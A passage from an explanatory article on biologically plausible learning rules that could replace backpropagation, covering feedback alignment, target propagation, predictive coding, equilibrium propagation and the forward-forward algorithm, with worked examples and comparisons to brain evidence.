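In a network of ten layers, the first hidden layer's error no longer takes nine steps to arrive. The anatomical requirements are also looser, because the feedback doesn't have to retrace the forward route. The experiments on Dale's principle described earlier used this method as their random-feedback comparison.

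Nøkland tested whether direct feedback could train a layer far from the output. He took a network with three hidden layers of 50 units, froze the first at random weights and trained the others on MNIST by backpropagation until the training error was about 5%. Then he unfroze the first layer and trained it with direct feedback. The error rose at first, then fell to zero over about 50 epochs (passes through the training data), much like the loss in the two-weight chain.

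He also proved a theorem that gives a partial explanation. If the teaching signal for each example keeps a constant direction, the resulting weight changes also tend to align the true backpropagated signal with it. Classification nearly meets this condition, because the output for the correct class is always too low and the outputs for the other classes are always too high, so the errors keep their signs. The theorem does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero.

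### Backward weights that match or learn

Sign symmetry is a compromise between random feedback and exact copies, in which each backward weight has the sign of the corresponding forward weight but not its size. As the earlier example with forward weights of 3 and −1 showed, this can give a hidden unit the wrong error on a particular trial, but it is right more often than random feedback. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) summarizes several studies in which sign-based methods came closer to backpropagation.

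A brain would still have to match the signs of its forward and feedback weights. Dale's principle seems to make this easier, since an excitatory cell has only positive outgoing weights. But if these cells all connected to every unit in the next layer, sign-matched feedback would give each of them the same sum of errors. Their feedback could differ only if they connected to different units.

Another possibility is for the backward weights to learn. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, David Zipser and David Rumelhart suggested giving each forward weight and its backward partner the same increments. If the two start out equal, they remain equal, and the computation is backpropagation. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack added weight decay in 1994, which removes the need for equal starting values:

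Δwₖᵢ = −η δₖaᵢ − γwₖᵢ

Δbᵢₖ = −η δₖaᵢ − γbᵢₖ

The two weights therefore converge, like the cross-connections of the self-assembling network. Both factors in the backward rule are available at the backward synapse if the cell carrying δₖ contacts neuron i directly. But the rule requires the two synapses, which are on different cells, to learn and decay at equal rates.

Weight mirrors, which Mohamed Akrout and colleagues proposed in 2019, learn the backward weights from noise. Suppose that the units of one layer fire randomly and independently, with mean 0 and variance σ², while the next layer simply adds up its weighted input. The average product of sending unit i's activity and receiving unit k's activity is

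⟨aᵢzₖ⟩ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ⟨aᵢaⱼ⟩ = σ²wₖᵢ

While one layer produces noise instead of processing its input, a Hebbian rule on the backward synapse accumulates a value proportional to the forward weight, and decay keeps that value from growing without limit. The rule doesn't require any synapse to have access to another's strength, but some mechanism would have to coordinate the noise periods across the network. Boeshertz and colleagues report that methods that learn the feedback generally come closer to backpropagation than sign symmetry does.

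### Why random feedback fails in deep networks

Fixed feedback works best in shallow networks with full connections between layers. It trains convolutional networks poorly, a failure that *Align, then memorise* (2020) calls notorious. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and the usual explanation has been that this sharing leaves them too little freedom to align with arbitrary feedback.

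Boeshertz and colleagues trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and found that feedback alignment lost accuracy as layers were added. In the four-layer network, the upper layers aligned with their feedback, but the lower ones did not. To look for a further cause, the researchers measured the effective rank of the gradients, which is roughly the number of independent directions that matter. It is 2 if two directions have equal strength, and about 1.4 if one is nine times as strong as the other. They sampled 100 gradients during training, so the highest possible value was 100. Backpropagation came close to that, while feedback alignment stayed below 20 and ended at 12. Successive updates under feedback alignment pointed in similar directions, so training explored only a small part of the space of possible weights.

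To test whether the low rank of the weight updates contributed to the failure, they changed the rank directly. Muon, an optimizer that gives every direction in a weight update equal strength, raised the four-layer network's accuracy from 59.5% to 69.5%, and accuracy no longer fell with depth. When they instead restricted updates to the two or five strongest directions, backpropagation lost little accuracy, but feedback alignment collapsed. This is good evidence that low rank causes some of the failure. Muon is less helpful as a theory of the brain, because it adjusts each synapse according to the changes at all the others in the same layer.

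A rival explanation is nonlinearity. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, point out that the correct feedback weights for a hidden unit depend on the state of the layers above it, whereas a fixed matrix applies the same weights in every state. For example, a hidden unit might affect the output through two routes, one that raises it and one that lowers it, with the input determining which is active. The correct feedback weight is then positive for some inputs and negative for others, so no fixed weight is correct for all of them.

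Their remedy gives each hidden layer a small nonlinear network that learns to predict the target from that layer's activity. The small network's derivatives provide the feedback. In a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, with each layer updated separately, this reached 81.5% accuracy, against 60.6% for direct feedback alignment and 92.2% for backpropagation. Another method in the same comparison, which trains a plain feedback matrix, reached 77.4%. Most of the gain over direct feedback alignment therefore seems to come from training the feedback, and only a few points from making it nonlinear. The small networks also compute their derivatives with transposed copies of their own weights, so they still need weight transport on a smaller scale.

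The argument from nonlinearity applies mainly to direct feedback, because layer-by-layer feedback multiplies the error by f′(z) at each layer, which blocks routes through inactive units. Layer-by-layer feedback alignment also fails in deep networks, so nonlinearity cannot be the whole explanation.

Alignment is an unreliable sign of success. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, trained residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a signal that passes straight through. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 60.7% accuracy, feedback alignment 34.5% and direct feedback alignment 29.7%. A network whose blocks stayed at their random starting weights, with only the input and output stages and the normalization learning, reached 34.9%. Random feedback therefore made the blocks no more useful than untrained ones, even though the average cosine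 with the true gradient was 0.48 for feedback alignment and 0.19 for the direct version. The average also doesn't show differences between blocks. In a four-block network, feedback alignment had a cosine of 0.95 in the last block and 0.01 in the first. Earlier studies that relied on accuracy and average alignment may therefore have overestimated how much the lower layers learned.

### Target propagation

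The feedback can also carry a desired activity instead of an error. Yann LeCun introduced this idea, known as target propagation, in the 1980s. Bengio (2014), in *How Auto-Encoders Could Provide Credit Assignment in Deep Networks via Target Propagation*, proposed learning the backward path with auto-encoders, which are pairs of mappings trained so that the second reconstructs the input of the first. He mainly wanted to assign credit through strongly nonlinear or all-or-nothing units. The derivative of such a unit can be zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes, but a learned inverse can still indicate a better state. He also suggested that brains might use a similar mechanism, but his case was largely theoretical.

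The procedure starts at the output, whose target is its current activity moved some way towards the right answer. If g is the learned inverse of the layer above, the target for hidden layer ℓ is

â(ℓ) = g(â(ℓ+1))

Each layer changes its forward weights to reduce the squared difference between its activity and its target. The backward weights learn separately to reconstruct each layer's activity from that of the layer above. Both kinds of learning are local. A target can be above or below the current activity, so no neuron needs a negative firing rate. However, each neuron must keep its activity, reconstruction and target separate.

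In the two-weight chain, the second connection doubles the hidden activity, so its inverse halves the output target of 2 to give a hidden target of 1. The hidden activity is 0.5, so w₁ should grow by 0.5, and that change alone would make the output exactly right. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by w₂, whereas target propagation divides the output target by w₂. If w₂ were 0.1, backpropagation would barely change w₁, while target propagation would set a hidden target of 20.

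Most real networks have no exact inverse, because different activities in one layer can produce the same activity in the next. Take two hidden units with activities 0.8 and 0.2 that feed one output through weights of 1. The output is 1, and the best guess at its cause is 0.5 and 0.5. Even if 1 is the right answer, plain target propagation will push the hidden units towards 0.5 each and erase the difference between them. *Difference Target Propagation* (2014) introduced a correction:

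â(ℓ) = a(ℓ) + g(â(ℓ+1)) − g(a(ℓ+1))

Now the hidden units don't change when the output is already right. If the output target is 1.2, the inverse's value for each unit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the hidden targets become 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The original experiments were not a pure test of the idea because they used the gradient of the loss to set the target for the last hidden layer, as *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) notes.

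### Targets and Gauss-Newton optimization

Dividing by a weight instead of multiplying by it suggests a connection with Gauss-Newton optimization, a method for reducing squared errors. It treats the network as linear and solves for the change that would remove the error. Let J be the table of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to the activities in one hidden layer. For a small output error e, backpropagation changes those activities in proportion to −Jᵀe, and target propagation in proportion to −J⁻¹e. In *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*, Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020) proved that the target propagation change is a Gauss-Newton step, taken separately for each layer, if the layers are invertible, the loss is the squared error, the network learns from one example at a time and the output target is very close to the current output. Target propagation then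 updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent, so it is a hybrid of the two optimization methods.

In networks without exact inverses, difference target propagation loses this property. It learns an inverse for each layer, but chaining those inverses together does not generally give the best inverse of the whole route to the output. As a result, part of each weight change has no effect on the output. Meulemans and colleagues therefore trained the feedback on the whole route, by adding noise to a hidden layer, letting it travel to the output and back, and reducing the difference between what left and what returned. With a penalty of strength λ on the size of the feedback, the ideal backward mapping has the slopes

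Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Imagine two separate routes with slopes of 2 and 0.5 and equal output errors. With λ = 0, the hidden changes are in the ratio 0.5 to 2, so the weaker route gets the larger change, as in Gauss-Newton. With λ = 100 they are about 0.019 and 0.005, close to the 4-to-1 ratio of backpropagation. The penalty thus sets where the method lies between the two.

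The best version sent targets directly from the output to each hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network trained this way had a test error of 50.4%, compared with 51.7% for difference target propagation and 45.6% for backpropagation. The gaps were clearer on MNIST when the researchers froze everything except the first hidden layer, so that the teaching signal had to reach the bottom of the network. The error was then 6.4%, compared with 10.6% for difference target propagation and 4.4% for backpropagation. In a small convolutional network, the method had an error of 24.0%, about the same as backpropagation's 24.4%, while direct feedback alignment had 30.0%. Meulemans and colleagues doubt that brains could coordinate the training procedure, which adds noise to only one layer at a time.

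The Gauss-Newton result is limited because the theorem covers only tiny steps, while the attraction of Gauss-Newton is that it can take large ones. *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion* (2021) also questions how much the result explains, arguing that all optimization methods become the same as their steps shrink to zero, since none of them then changes anything. This goes too far, because the directions of the steps can still differ, as the two routes above show.

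Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson (2026), in *Trust Your Targets*, add that a Gauss-Newton step on the activities is not a Gauss-Newton step on the weights. With a single example, the weights can change to meet any target. With many examples, the same weights must serve them all, so most targets cannot be met exactly, and each miss should be weighted by its effect on the output. Their method accounts for this. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, it matched the accuracy of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with about a tenth of the computation, measured in backward passes. However, it solves a system of equations in each layer at every step, so its speed is little evidence of what synapses could do.

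Target propagation can also work without a learned inverse. *Forward Target Propagation* (2025) passes the label and the current output through one fixed random matrix and adds the difference between the results to the first hidden layer's activity to form that layer's target. A second forward pass then starts from this target and uses the ordinary forward weights to compute targets for the other layers. The method needs no backward path through the hidden layers, but the network has to keep the activity from the two passes separate.

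In 2022 Maxence Ernoult and colleagues trained the feedback connections in difference target propagation to produce the same targets as backpropagation. The backward mappings then approximate the transposes of the forward weights instead of their inverses, so the method learns the feedback weights that weight transport would have copied. Predictive coding is a theory in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of another. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) finds that as activity in such a network settles, its teaching signal can lie anywhere between those of backpropagation and target propagation.

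## Predictive coding

Target propagation computes a desired activity for each hidden layer, whereas in predictive coding the hidden activity moves towards a desired state through the influence of the layers above and below. The theory became well known through a 1999 model of the visual cortex by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, who wanted to explain why a visual neuron's response depends on what surrounds the part of the image it covers. In their model, each area sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its activity and sends only the difference, the prediction error, upward. The higher area then adjusts its activity to shrink the error, and its synapses slowly change to improve later predictions. Because the sensory input serves as the target, the model needs no labels.

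In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) adapted the theory to learning with a target output. They fixed the input at one end of the network and the correct output at the other. Predictions then run from input to output, as in an ordinary feedforward network, and errors run back. This reverses the direction of prediction in Rao and Ballard's hierarchy but keeps the same equations.

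### Energy, activity and weights

Each unit i has a value xᵢ and sends f(xᵢ) to the next layer. In an ordinary network, xᵢ would simply equal the unit's summed input. Here the summed input is only a prediction of xᵢ, and the prediction error is what remains:

εᵢ = xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

The energy of the network is half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½ Σᵢ εᵢ²

When only the input is fixed, every error can reach zero, and the network gives the same output as an ordinary network with the same weights. Fixing the output at its target creates an error there, and the hidden values start to move down the slope of the energy. Each xᵢ affects the energy through its own error and through the predictions it sends to the units k that it feeds. Differentiating both terms gives the change in activity, with a small step size γ:

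Δxᵢ = γ [−εᵢ + f′(xᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ εₖ]

The first term pulls the unit towards the value predicted for it. The second pulls it towards a value that would improve its own predictions. Once the activity has settled, each weight also moves down the slope of the energy, with a learning rate α:

Δwᵢⱼ = α εᵢ f(xⱼ)

This is a local, Hebbian rule if a separate error neuron represents εᵢ, because the connection from j then ends on that neuron.

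In the two-weight chain, the input is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, and the output now stays fixed at its target of 2. The hidden value starts at 0.5, so the hidden error is 0 and the output error is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. With γ = 0.1, the first step raises the hidden value by 0.1 × (0 + 2 × 1) = 0.2, to 0.7. The next two steps raise it to 0.8 and 0.85, and it settles at 0.9, where the effects of the two errors on it cancel. The hidden error is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the output error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

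The change in w₁ is proportional to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the change in w₂ to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Backpropagation gives 2 and 0.5. Both methods raise both weights, but backpropagation changes w₁ four times as much as w₂, while predictive coding changes it only about 2.2 times as much. The settled value of 0.9 lies between the 0.5 of the forward pass and the hidden target of 1 that target propagation would set.

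Predictive coding is still following a slope here, but the slope of a different function. Putting the settled hidden value back into the energy gives

(2 − w₁w₂)² / 2(1 + w₂²)

which is the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w₂². Raising w₂ lowers this quantity both by reducing the error and by increasing the divisor, and these effects contribute 0.1 and 0.08 to the total of 0.18. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, derives a similar rescaling for deep linear networks.

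The activity equation uses the forward weight wₖᵢ to carry errors back, so predictive coding still has the weight transport problem. But the learning rule changes the forward and backward weights by the same amount, so weight decay would align them, as in Kolen and Pollack's scheme.

### When it matches backpropagation

When the activity stops changing, the errors satisfy

εᵢ = f′(xᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ εₖ

This has the same form as backpropagation's equation for δᵢ, except that it uses the settled values of x instead of those from the forward pass. The two algorithms therefore agree closely when the target barely changes the hidden activity. Whittington and Bogacz point out that this happens when the network's output is already close to the target. With a target of 1.1, the hidden value in the chain settles at 0.54, and the change in w₁ is about 3.7 times the change in w₂.

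Whittington and Bogacz also show that the disturbance shrinks if the output error is divided by a large number representing the assumed variance, or unreliability, of the output. If that variance is 100, the hidden value settles at about 0.52. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 to compensate gives weight changes of 1.92 and 0.50, nearly the same as backpropagation's. In tests on MNIST, networks with two hidden layers of 600 units reached a validation error of 1.7% to 1.8% with backpropagation and with predictive coding at a variance of either 1 or 100. Good learning on this task therefore did not require close agreement with the gradient. They concede that learning from very small errors is less biologically plausible.

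Later researchers made the match exact with the "fixed prediction assumption", which Rosenbaum (2022) reviews in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*. Each layer's prediction stays at its forward-pass value while the activity changes, and the weight updates also use forward-pass activity. In the chain, the output error stays at 1 and the hidden value rises until its error is 2. The weight updates are then 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, exactly as in backpropagation.

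Rosenbaum proved that with a step size of 1, this procedure computes every error exactly after as many iterations as the network has layers. But each error then changes only once, as the signal moves back one layer at a time, so he calls the result "just backpropagation with extra steps". His six-layer network for CIFAR-10 took 58 seconds to train with backpropagation, 300 seconds with this version and 848 seconds with 20 smaller steps per update. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) approximate the gradient in another way, by nudging the output slightly towards the target instead of fixing it there.

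The fixed predictions also make predictive coding less biologically plausible, because each neuron has to keep its forward-pass value while its activity changes. The same storage problem makes backpropagation awkward for a brain. Without fixed predictions, Rosenbaum's five-layer network still did about as well as backpropagation on MNIST, but the weight changes in its first two layers differed substantially from the gradient, and the loss of the larger CIFAR-10 network grew during training. It is hard to claim that the same version of predictive coding is equivalent to backpropagation and also works in a distinctive way.

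### Prospective configuration

Bogacz has since argued that the difference is an advantage. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, calls the principle "prospective configuration". Under backpropagation, the weights change first, and the activity changes the next time the network runs. In predictive coding, the activity first moves to roughly the state it should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that state permanent. In the chain, the hidden value first moves to 0.9. Changing w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 would then make the input produce that value without the target.

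Their main example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. In the network, one hidden unit feeds both the sound and smell outputs. The input and all weights are 1, so both outputs start at 1. The targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

Consider a linear network in which one hidden unit predicts both a smell and a sound. The input and all weights are 1, and the smell prediction is correct, but the sound output should be 0. Backpropagation reduces both the weight to the sound and the input weight, which the two outputs share. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update lowers the sound output from 1 to 0.64, but also lowers the smell output from 1 to 0.8. In predictive coding, the hidden value first falls from 1 to 2/3, which creates a positive error at the smell output. The weight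 to the smell therefore increases while the other two weights decrease. After one update, the sound output is 0.85 and the smell output is 0.97. Predictive coding corrects the sound less in one update, but the smell output falls by only about 0.17 for each unit of decrease in the sound output, compared with 0.56 for backpropagation.

This interference grows with depth under backpropagation, because changes in different layers affect each other's results. Song and colleagues measured how directly one update moved the output towards its target in random linear networks with up to 25 layers of weights. The updates stayed much more direct with predictive coding than with backpropagation. The researchers then trained classifiers on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. With 15 layers and 60 training images per class, the test error fell faster with predictive coding, and this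 advantage grew with depth.

Predictive coding also did better when:

- the weights changed after every single image, instead of after a batch
- training switched every four updates between two sets of clothing categories, which tests how much old learning survives
- the labels of five of the ten outputs changed places every 64 passes through the data
- only a few training images were available
- a network had to learn the value of actions in three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart

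It also had lower error on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm, so a poor setting for backpropagation is unlikely to explain the results.

Song and colleagues counted speed in weight updates, but most updates needed about 60 steps of settling first. Their standard networks for classifying clothing images had only 32 units in each hidden layer. They chose small networks because large ones exceed 95% accuracy with either algorithm, which leaves no difference to measure. That is a reasonable way to compare learning rules, but the advantage may matter little when a network has spare capacity. Innocenti, who also works on predictive coding, writes that its claimed advantages "have not been consistently observed". Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, found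 that accuracy usually declines beyond five to seven layers because too little of the error reaches the early layers. This is hard to reconcile with a general advantage in deep networks.

### Fits to human and animal learning

Song and colleagues also fitted the model to existing experiments. In one, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. During training, the force pushed in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. The experimenters later ran a single trial that paired the red background with the force that had gone with blue. People's movements on blue trials then changed, although that trial had shown only red.

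Predictive coding easily explains this in a network with one hidden unit for each context. The unexpected force activates the hidden "blue" unit through the connection learned in training, and the weights from that unit can then change. Under backpropagation, the "blue" unit stays inactive when the background is red, so none of its outgoing weights change.

The other human experiment used brain scans from people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to pay, with the odds sometimes swapping. After a loss, a signal of expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex fell if people chose the same option again but rose if they switched, as if the loss had made the other option seem better. The predictive coding network reproduced this pattern, but the backpropagation network did not. The group reports a similar result for fear conditioning in rats, where feedback can change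 what an animal learns about an absent stimulus.

These fits are only suggestive evidence for predictive coding. In each human experiment, the researchers adjusted four quantities, such as the learning rate and the scale of the output, to match four average measurements, so a close match was not a severe test. The comparison is still informative because backpropagation had the same freedom and failed. The small networks were also built with hidden units that matched the structure of the task, although larger, fully connected ones reproduced the movement data too. Bayesian models had already explained the human data by assuming that people infer the hidden context before they learn. The results therefore support inference before learning more strongly than they support predictive coding as the way the brain does it.

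### Do brains have error neurons?

In its simplest form, the theory requires a separate error neuron for each neuron that represents a value. Many experiments have found cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal should expect. In the best-known case, visuomotor mismatch, a mouse runs through a virtual corridor that moves past in step with its running. When the display briefly stops, some neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond strongly. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, list mismatch responses in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and argue that layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons encode errors in visual, motor and auditory areas.

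O'Reilly (2026) disagrees in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, because he thinks cortical neurons are too densely interconnected to keep predictions, outcomes and errors in separate populations and pathways. Citing a 2020 review by Walsh and colleagues, among others, he says there is no significant evidence for such segregation, and that cortical areas instead represent information redundantly. O'Reilly defends a rival theory, in which the error is a change in the activity of the same neurons over time, but his objection does not depend on that theory being right.

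A mismatch response alone cannot settle the dispute. In O'Reilly's theory, ordinary neurons also change their activity when an outcome contradicts a prediction, so an electrode could record a burst at the same moment in either case. A neuron might also respond strongly to a rare stimulus only because it has not recently adapted to it. Conversely, Rosenbaum found that the size of the prediction errors in a large image classifier did not necessarily follow the surprising features of the image. A more decisive test would be whether the candidate cells fall silent when a prediction is correct but the stimulus remains, and whether silencing them stops the specific weight changes that predictive coding assigns to them.

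O'Reilly also objects that the standard model sends only errors to higher areas, whereas those areas clearly represent the stimulus. This objection is weaker, because every level of a predictive coding network also contains value neurons, which settle into a representation of the stimulus even though their input from below consists of errors. The segregation objection applies more strongly to Rao and Ballard's original circuit than to newer ones. Max and colleagues' model, for example, puts errors in layer 2/3 and representations in layer 5, but needs no one-to-one pairing between them and allows connections that skip levels. Mismatch responses are well established, but it is still uncertain whether the neurons that produce them form a separate class with the connections that predictive coding requires.

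## Learning from the difference between two states of activity

O'Reilly's rival theory belongs to a family of algorithms in which no neurons are dedicated to signaling errors. The network settles into one state of activity with only its input, and into another when the correct outcome also influences it. Each synapse changes according to the difference between the two states. In most of these networks, activity flows in both directions at once, but the activity-difference scheme of Lillicrap and colleagues uses a similar idea with separate forward and backward passes.

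### Boltzmann machines and contrastive Hebbian learning

David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced the two phases in 1985 with the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random. Every connection has the same strength in both directions. Each pattern of activity has an energy E, which is low when units joined by strong positive connections are active together. As Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, a pattern occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T sets the amount of randomness. Lowering a pattern's energy by T makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

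Learning should make the network produce the right patterns by itself. The rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = η (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with the data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ without the data)

where s is a unit's state and the brackets mean an average over time. The first term lowers the energy of patterns that occur when the data hold some units fixed. The second raises the energy of patterns that the network produces when it runs freely. Learning stops when the two averages agree. Because the units are random, each average takes a long time to collect.

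Contrastive Hebbian learning replaces the random units with smooth ones that settle into a single state:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (xᵢ⁺xⱼ⁺ − xᵢ⁻xⱼ⁻)

The minus marks activity in the free phase, and the plus marks activity while the output is held at its target. According to *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022), the method began as a way to avoid the runaway growth of plain Hebbian learning. The method also makes the weight change depend on the target. If the sending unit stays at 0.5 and the target raises the receiving unit from 0.4 to 0.6, the weight rises by 0.1η. If the target instead lowers the receiving unit to 0.2, the weight falls by the same amount.

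The method can work poorly when the energy has several local minima. Learning reduces the energy of the fixed-output state minus that of the free state, and this difference only makes sense as a loss if the free state has the lower energy. If the two phases settle in different minima, the difference can become negative, and learning usually deteriorates.

Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung proved in 2003 that contrastive Hebbian learning is equivalent to backpropagation in a layered network whose feedback connections are extremely weak copies of the forward ones. The free phase is then almost an ordinary forward pass, and fixing the output disturbs the hidden layers only slightly. But the disturbance shrinks at every layer it crosses. If feedback has 1% of the forward strength, the signal is a millionth its original size after three layers, so small that noise in the neurons would drown it out.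 The weights there also need a learning rate about a million times higher to compensate.

### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, keep the feedback strong and weaken the influence of the target instead. In the second phase, the target only nudges the output. If E is the energy of the network and C is the loss, the activity settles to a minimum of

F = E + βC

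where β is the strength of the nudge. With β = 0 the network is free, and as β grows without limit the output becomes fixed at the target, as in contrastive Hebbian learning.

The gradient follows from a short argument. Write s(β) for the settled activity at nudge strength β, and G for the value of F in that state. G depends on the weights and on β. A small change in β affects G directly, through the term βC, and also indirectly, by moving the activity. The indirect effect vanishes, because the slope of F with respect to activity is zero at a minimum. The same is true of a small change in a weight w, so

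∂G/∂β = C  and  ∂G/∂w = ∂E/∂w

with both right-hand sides measured at s(β). Differentiating G by β and then by w gives the same result as differentiating in the opposite order. Therefore

dC/dw = d/dβ (∂E/∂w)

At β = 0, the left side is the slope of the loss for the free network, which is the gradient that backpropagation computes. The right side is a rate of change, so two settled states are enough to estimate it:

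dC/dw ≈ (1/β) [∂E/∂w at s(β) − ∂E/∂w at s(0)]

The estimate becomes exact as β approaches zero. The argument doesn't depend on layers, so it covers any network whose activity settles to a minimum of an energy. In Scellier and Bengio's network, ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ is minus the product of the two units' firing rates, so the rule is contrastive Hebbian learning with the weight change divided by β. A small nudge also keeps the second state close to the first, which avoids the problem of the two states settling in different valleys of the energy.

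That energy would not work for the two-weight chain, because two linear units joined by a weight of 2 in both directions would excite each other without limit. The predictive coding energy does work:

F = ½(h − w₁)² + ½(y − w₂h)² + ½β(y − 2)²

Here h is the hidden activity, y is the output, and the input is 1. In the free state both prediction errors are zero. Kerjan and colleagues note that a single forward pass finds this state and that the state contributes nothing to the update, so the update depends only on the nudged state. With β = 0.1, h moves from 0.5 to 0.633 and y from 1 to 1.333. The hidden error is 0.133, and dividing it by β gives an update for w₁ of 1.33. With β = 0.01 the update is 1.90, compared with the exact value of 2. The update for any β is 2/(1 + 5β).

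A very small β makes the estimated update sensitive to noise. At β = 0.01, the hidden unit moves by only 0.019. Since the rule divides by β, a random fluctuation of 0.01 in that unit would change the estimated update by 1, which is half its correct value.

### Nudging in both directions

The error in the estimate is roughly proportional to β, so it changes sign when the nudge does. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (2020), Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues therefore nudge the output towards the target, then away from it, and divide the difference between the two states by 2β. This centered version cancels the part of the error proportional to β and leaves an error roughly proportional to β². In the chain the estimate becomes 2/(1 − 25β²), which is 2.005 at β = 0.01.

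At β = 0.1 the centered estimate is 2.67, no closer to 2 than the one-sided estimate. A nudge away from the target weakens the forces that hold the activity in place, and in the chain a nudge of −0.2 removes the minimum, so the activity would grow without limit. Centering improves the estimate only when the nudge is already fairly small.

The bias matters a great deal in deeper networks. Laborieux and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. With one-sided nudging, the test error was 86.64%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Centered nudging reduced it to 12.45%, compared with 11.10% for backpropagation through time, the form of backpropagation for networks with loops. Choosing the direction of the nudge at random for each update cancels the bias on average. Four of five such runs averaged 12.61% error, but the fifth failed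 to learn.

These networks used the same weights in both directions, so they still relied on weight transport. With separate forward and backward weights, the error was 75.47%. When Laborieux and colleagues gave each pair of weights equal changes and equal decay, following Kolen and Pollack, the pairs aligned and the error fell to about 13%. Centering is harder to justify biologically, because an animal's surroundings supply the correct outcome but nothing obvious would push its neurons the same distance in the wrong direction.

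### Waiting for equilibrium

All these methods require waiting for the activity to settle. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on MNIST, with errors of 2% to 3% on images outside the training set. The free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three, and each step lasted half of a unit's time constant. If that constant were 10 milliseconds, the three-layer network would take 2.5 seconds to settle on one image, which is far slower than human vision. Scellier and Bengio had already shortened the wait by storing the settled state for every training image and starting from it the next time the image was shown, which no brain could plausibly do.

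The second phase was much shorter, at four to eight steps, because the network's activity only had to start changing. With the predictive coding energy, the free phase is also short on a computer, which can calculate the layers in order, so most of the computation for settling is in the nudged phase. In either case, the input has to stay constant through both phases.

Scellier and Bengio also describe a version that avoids the memory problem because the synapse doesn't store the free state. While the network moves from the free state to the nudged one, each weight changes at the same rate as the product of the two neurons' firing rates, so its total change equals the difference between the product's values in the two states. As in the scheme of Lillicrap and colleagues, something still has to switch learning off before the network returns to its free state.

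### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 avoids sending anything back. It compares the activity caused by two different inputs, one real and one false. In its supervised form, the real input is an image combined with its correct label, and the false one is an image combined with a wrong label. Each layer tries to be strongly active for real inputs and weakly active for false ones. Hinton measured this with the layer's "goodness", the sum of its squared activities:

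G = Σᵢ yᵢ²  and  p = 1/(1 + exp(θ − G))

where θ is a threshold and p is the probability that the layer assigns to the input being real. With units that are either silent or linear, the changes for an active unit are

Δwᵢⱼ = 2η(1 − p) yᵢxⱼ for a real input

Δwᵢⱼ = −2ηp yᵢxⱼ for a false one

The rule is Hebbian for real inputs and anti-Hebbian for false ones, and the only signal from outside the synapse is one number for the whole layer. It needs no weight transport, no stored activity from other layers and no settling. Each layer rescales its activity to a standard size before passing it on, since the next layer could otherwise use the previous layer's goodness without learning anything new.

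The forward-forward algorithm doesn't assign credit between layers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one deep network. If the false images happen to have thicker strokes than the real ones, the first layer can tell them apart by thickness alone, and may discard the shapes that a later layer needs. Backpropagation would correct this by sending the later layer's error back to the first layer. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) reports results comparable with backpropagation on data outside computer vision, but good results on tasks that shallow networks can handle don't show that the layers cooperate. A brain using this algorithm would also need a source of convincing false inputs and some way to mark them as false.

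### Prediction and outcome in the cortex

O'Reilly's temporal derivative model applies the two-phase idea to the neocortex. He derived an early form in 1996, using two-way excitatory connections like those between cortical areas. The first phase represents a prediction and the second the actual outcome, and the full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

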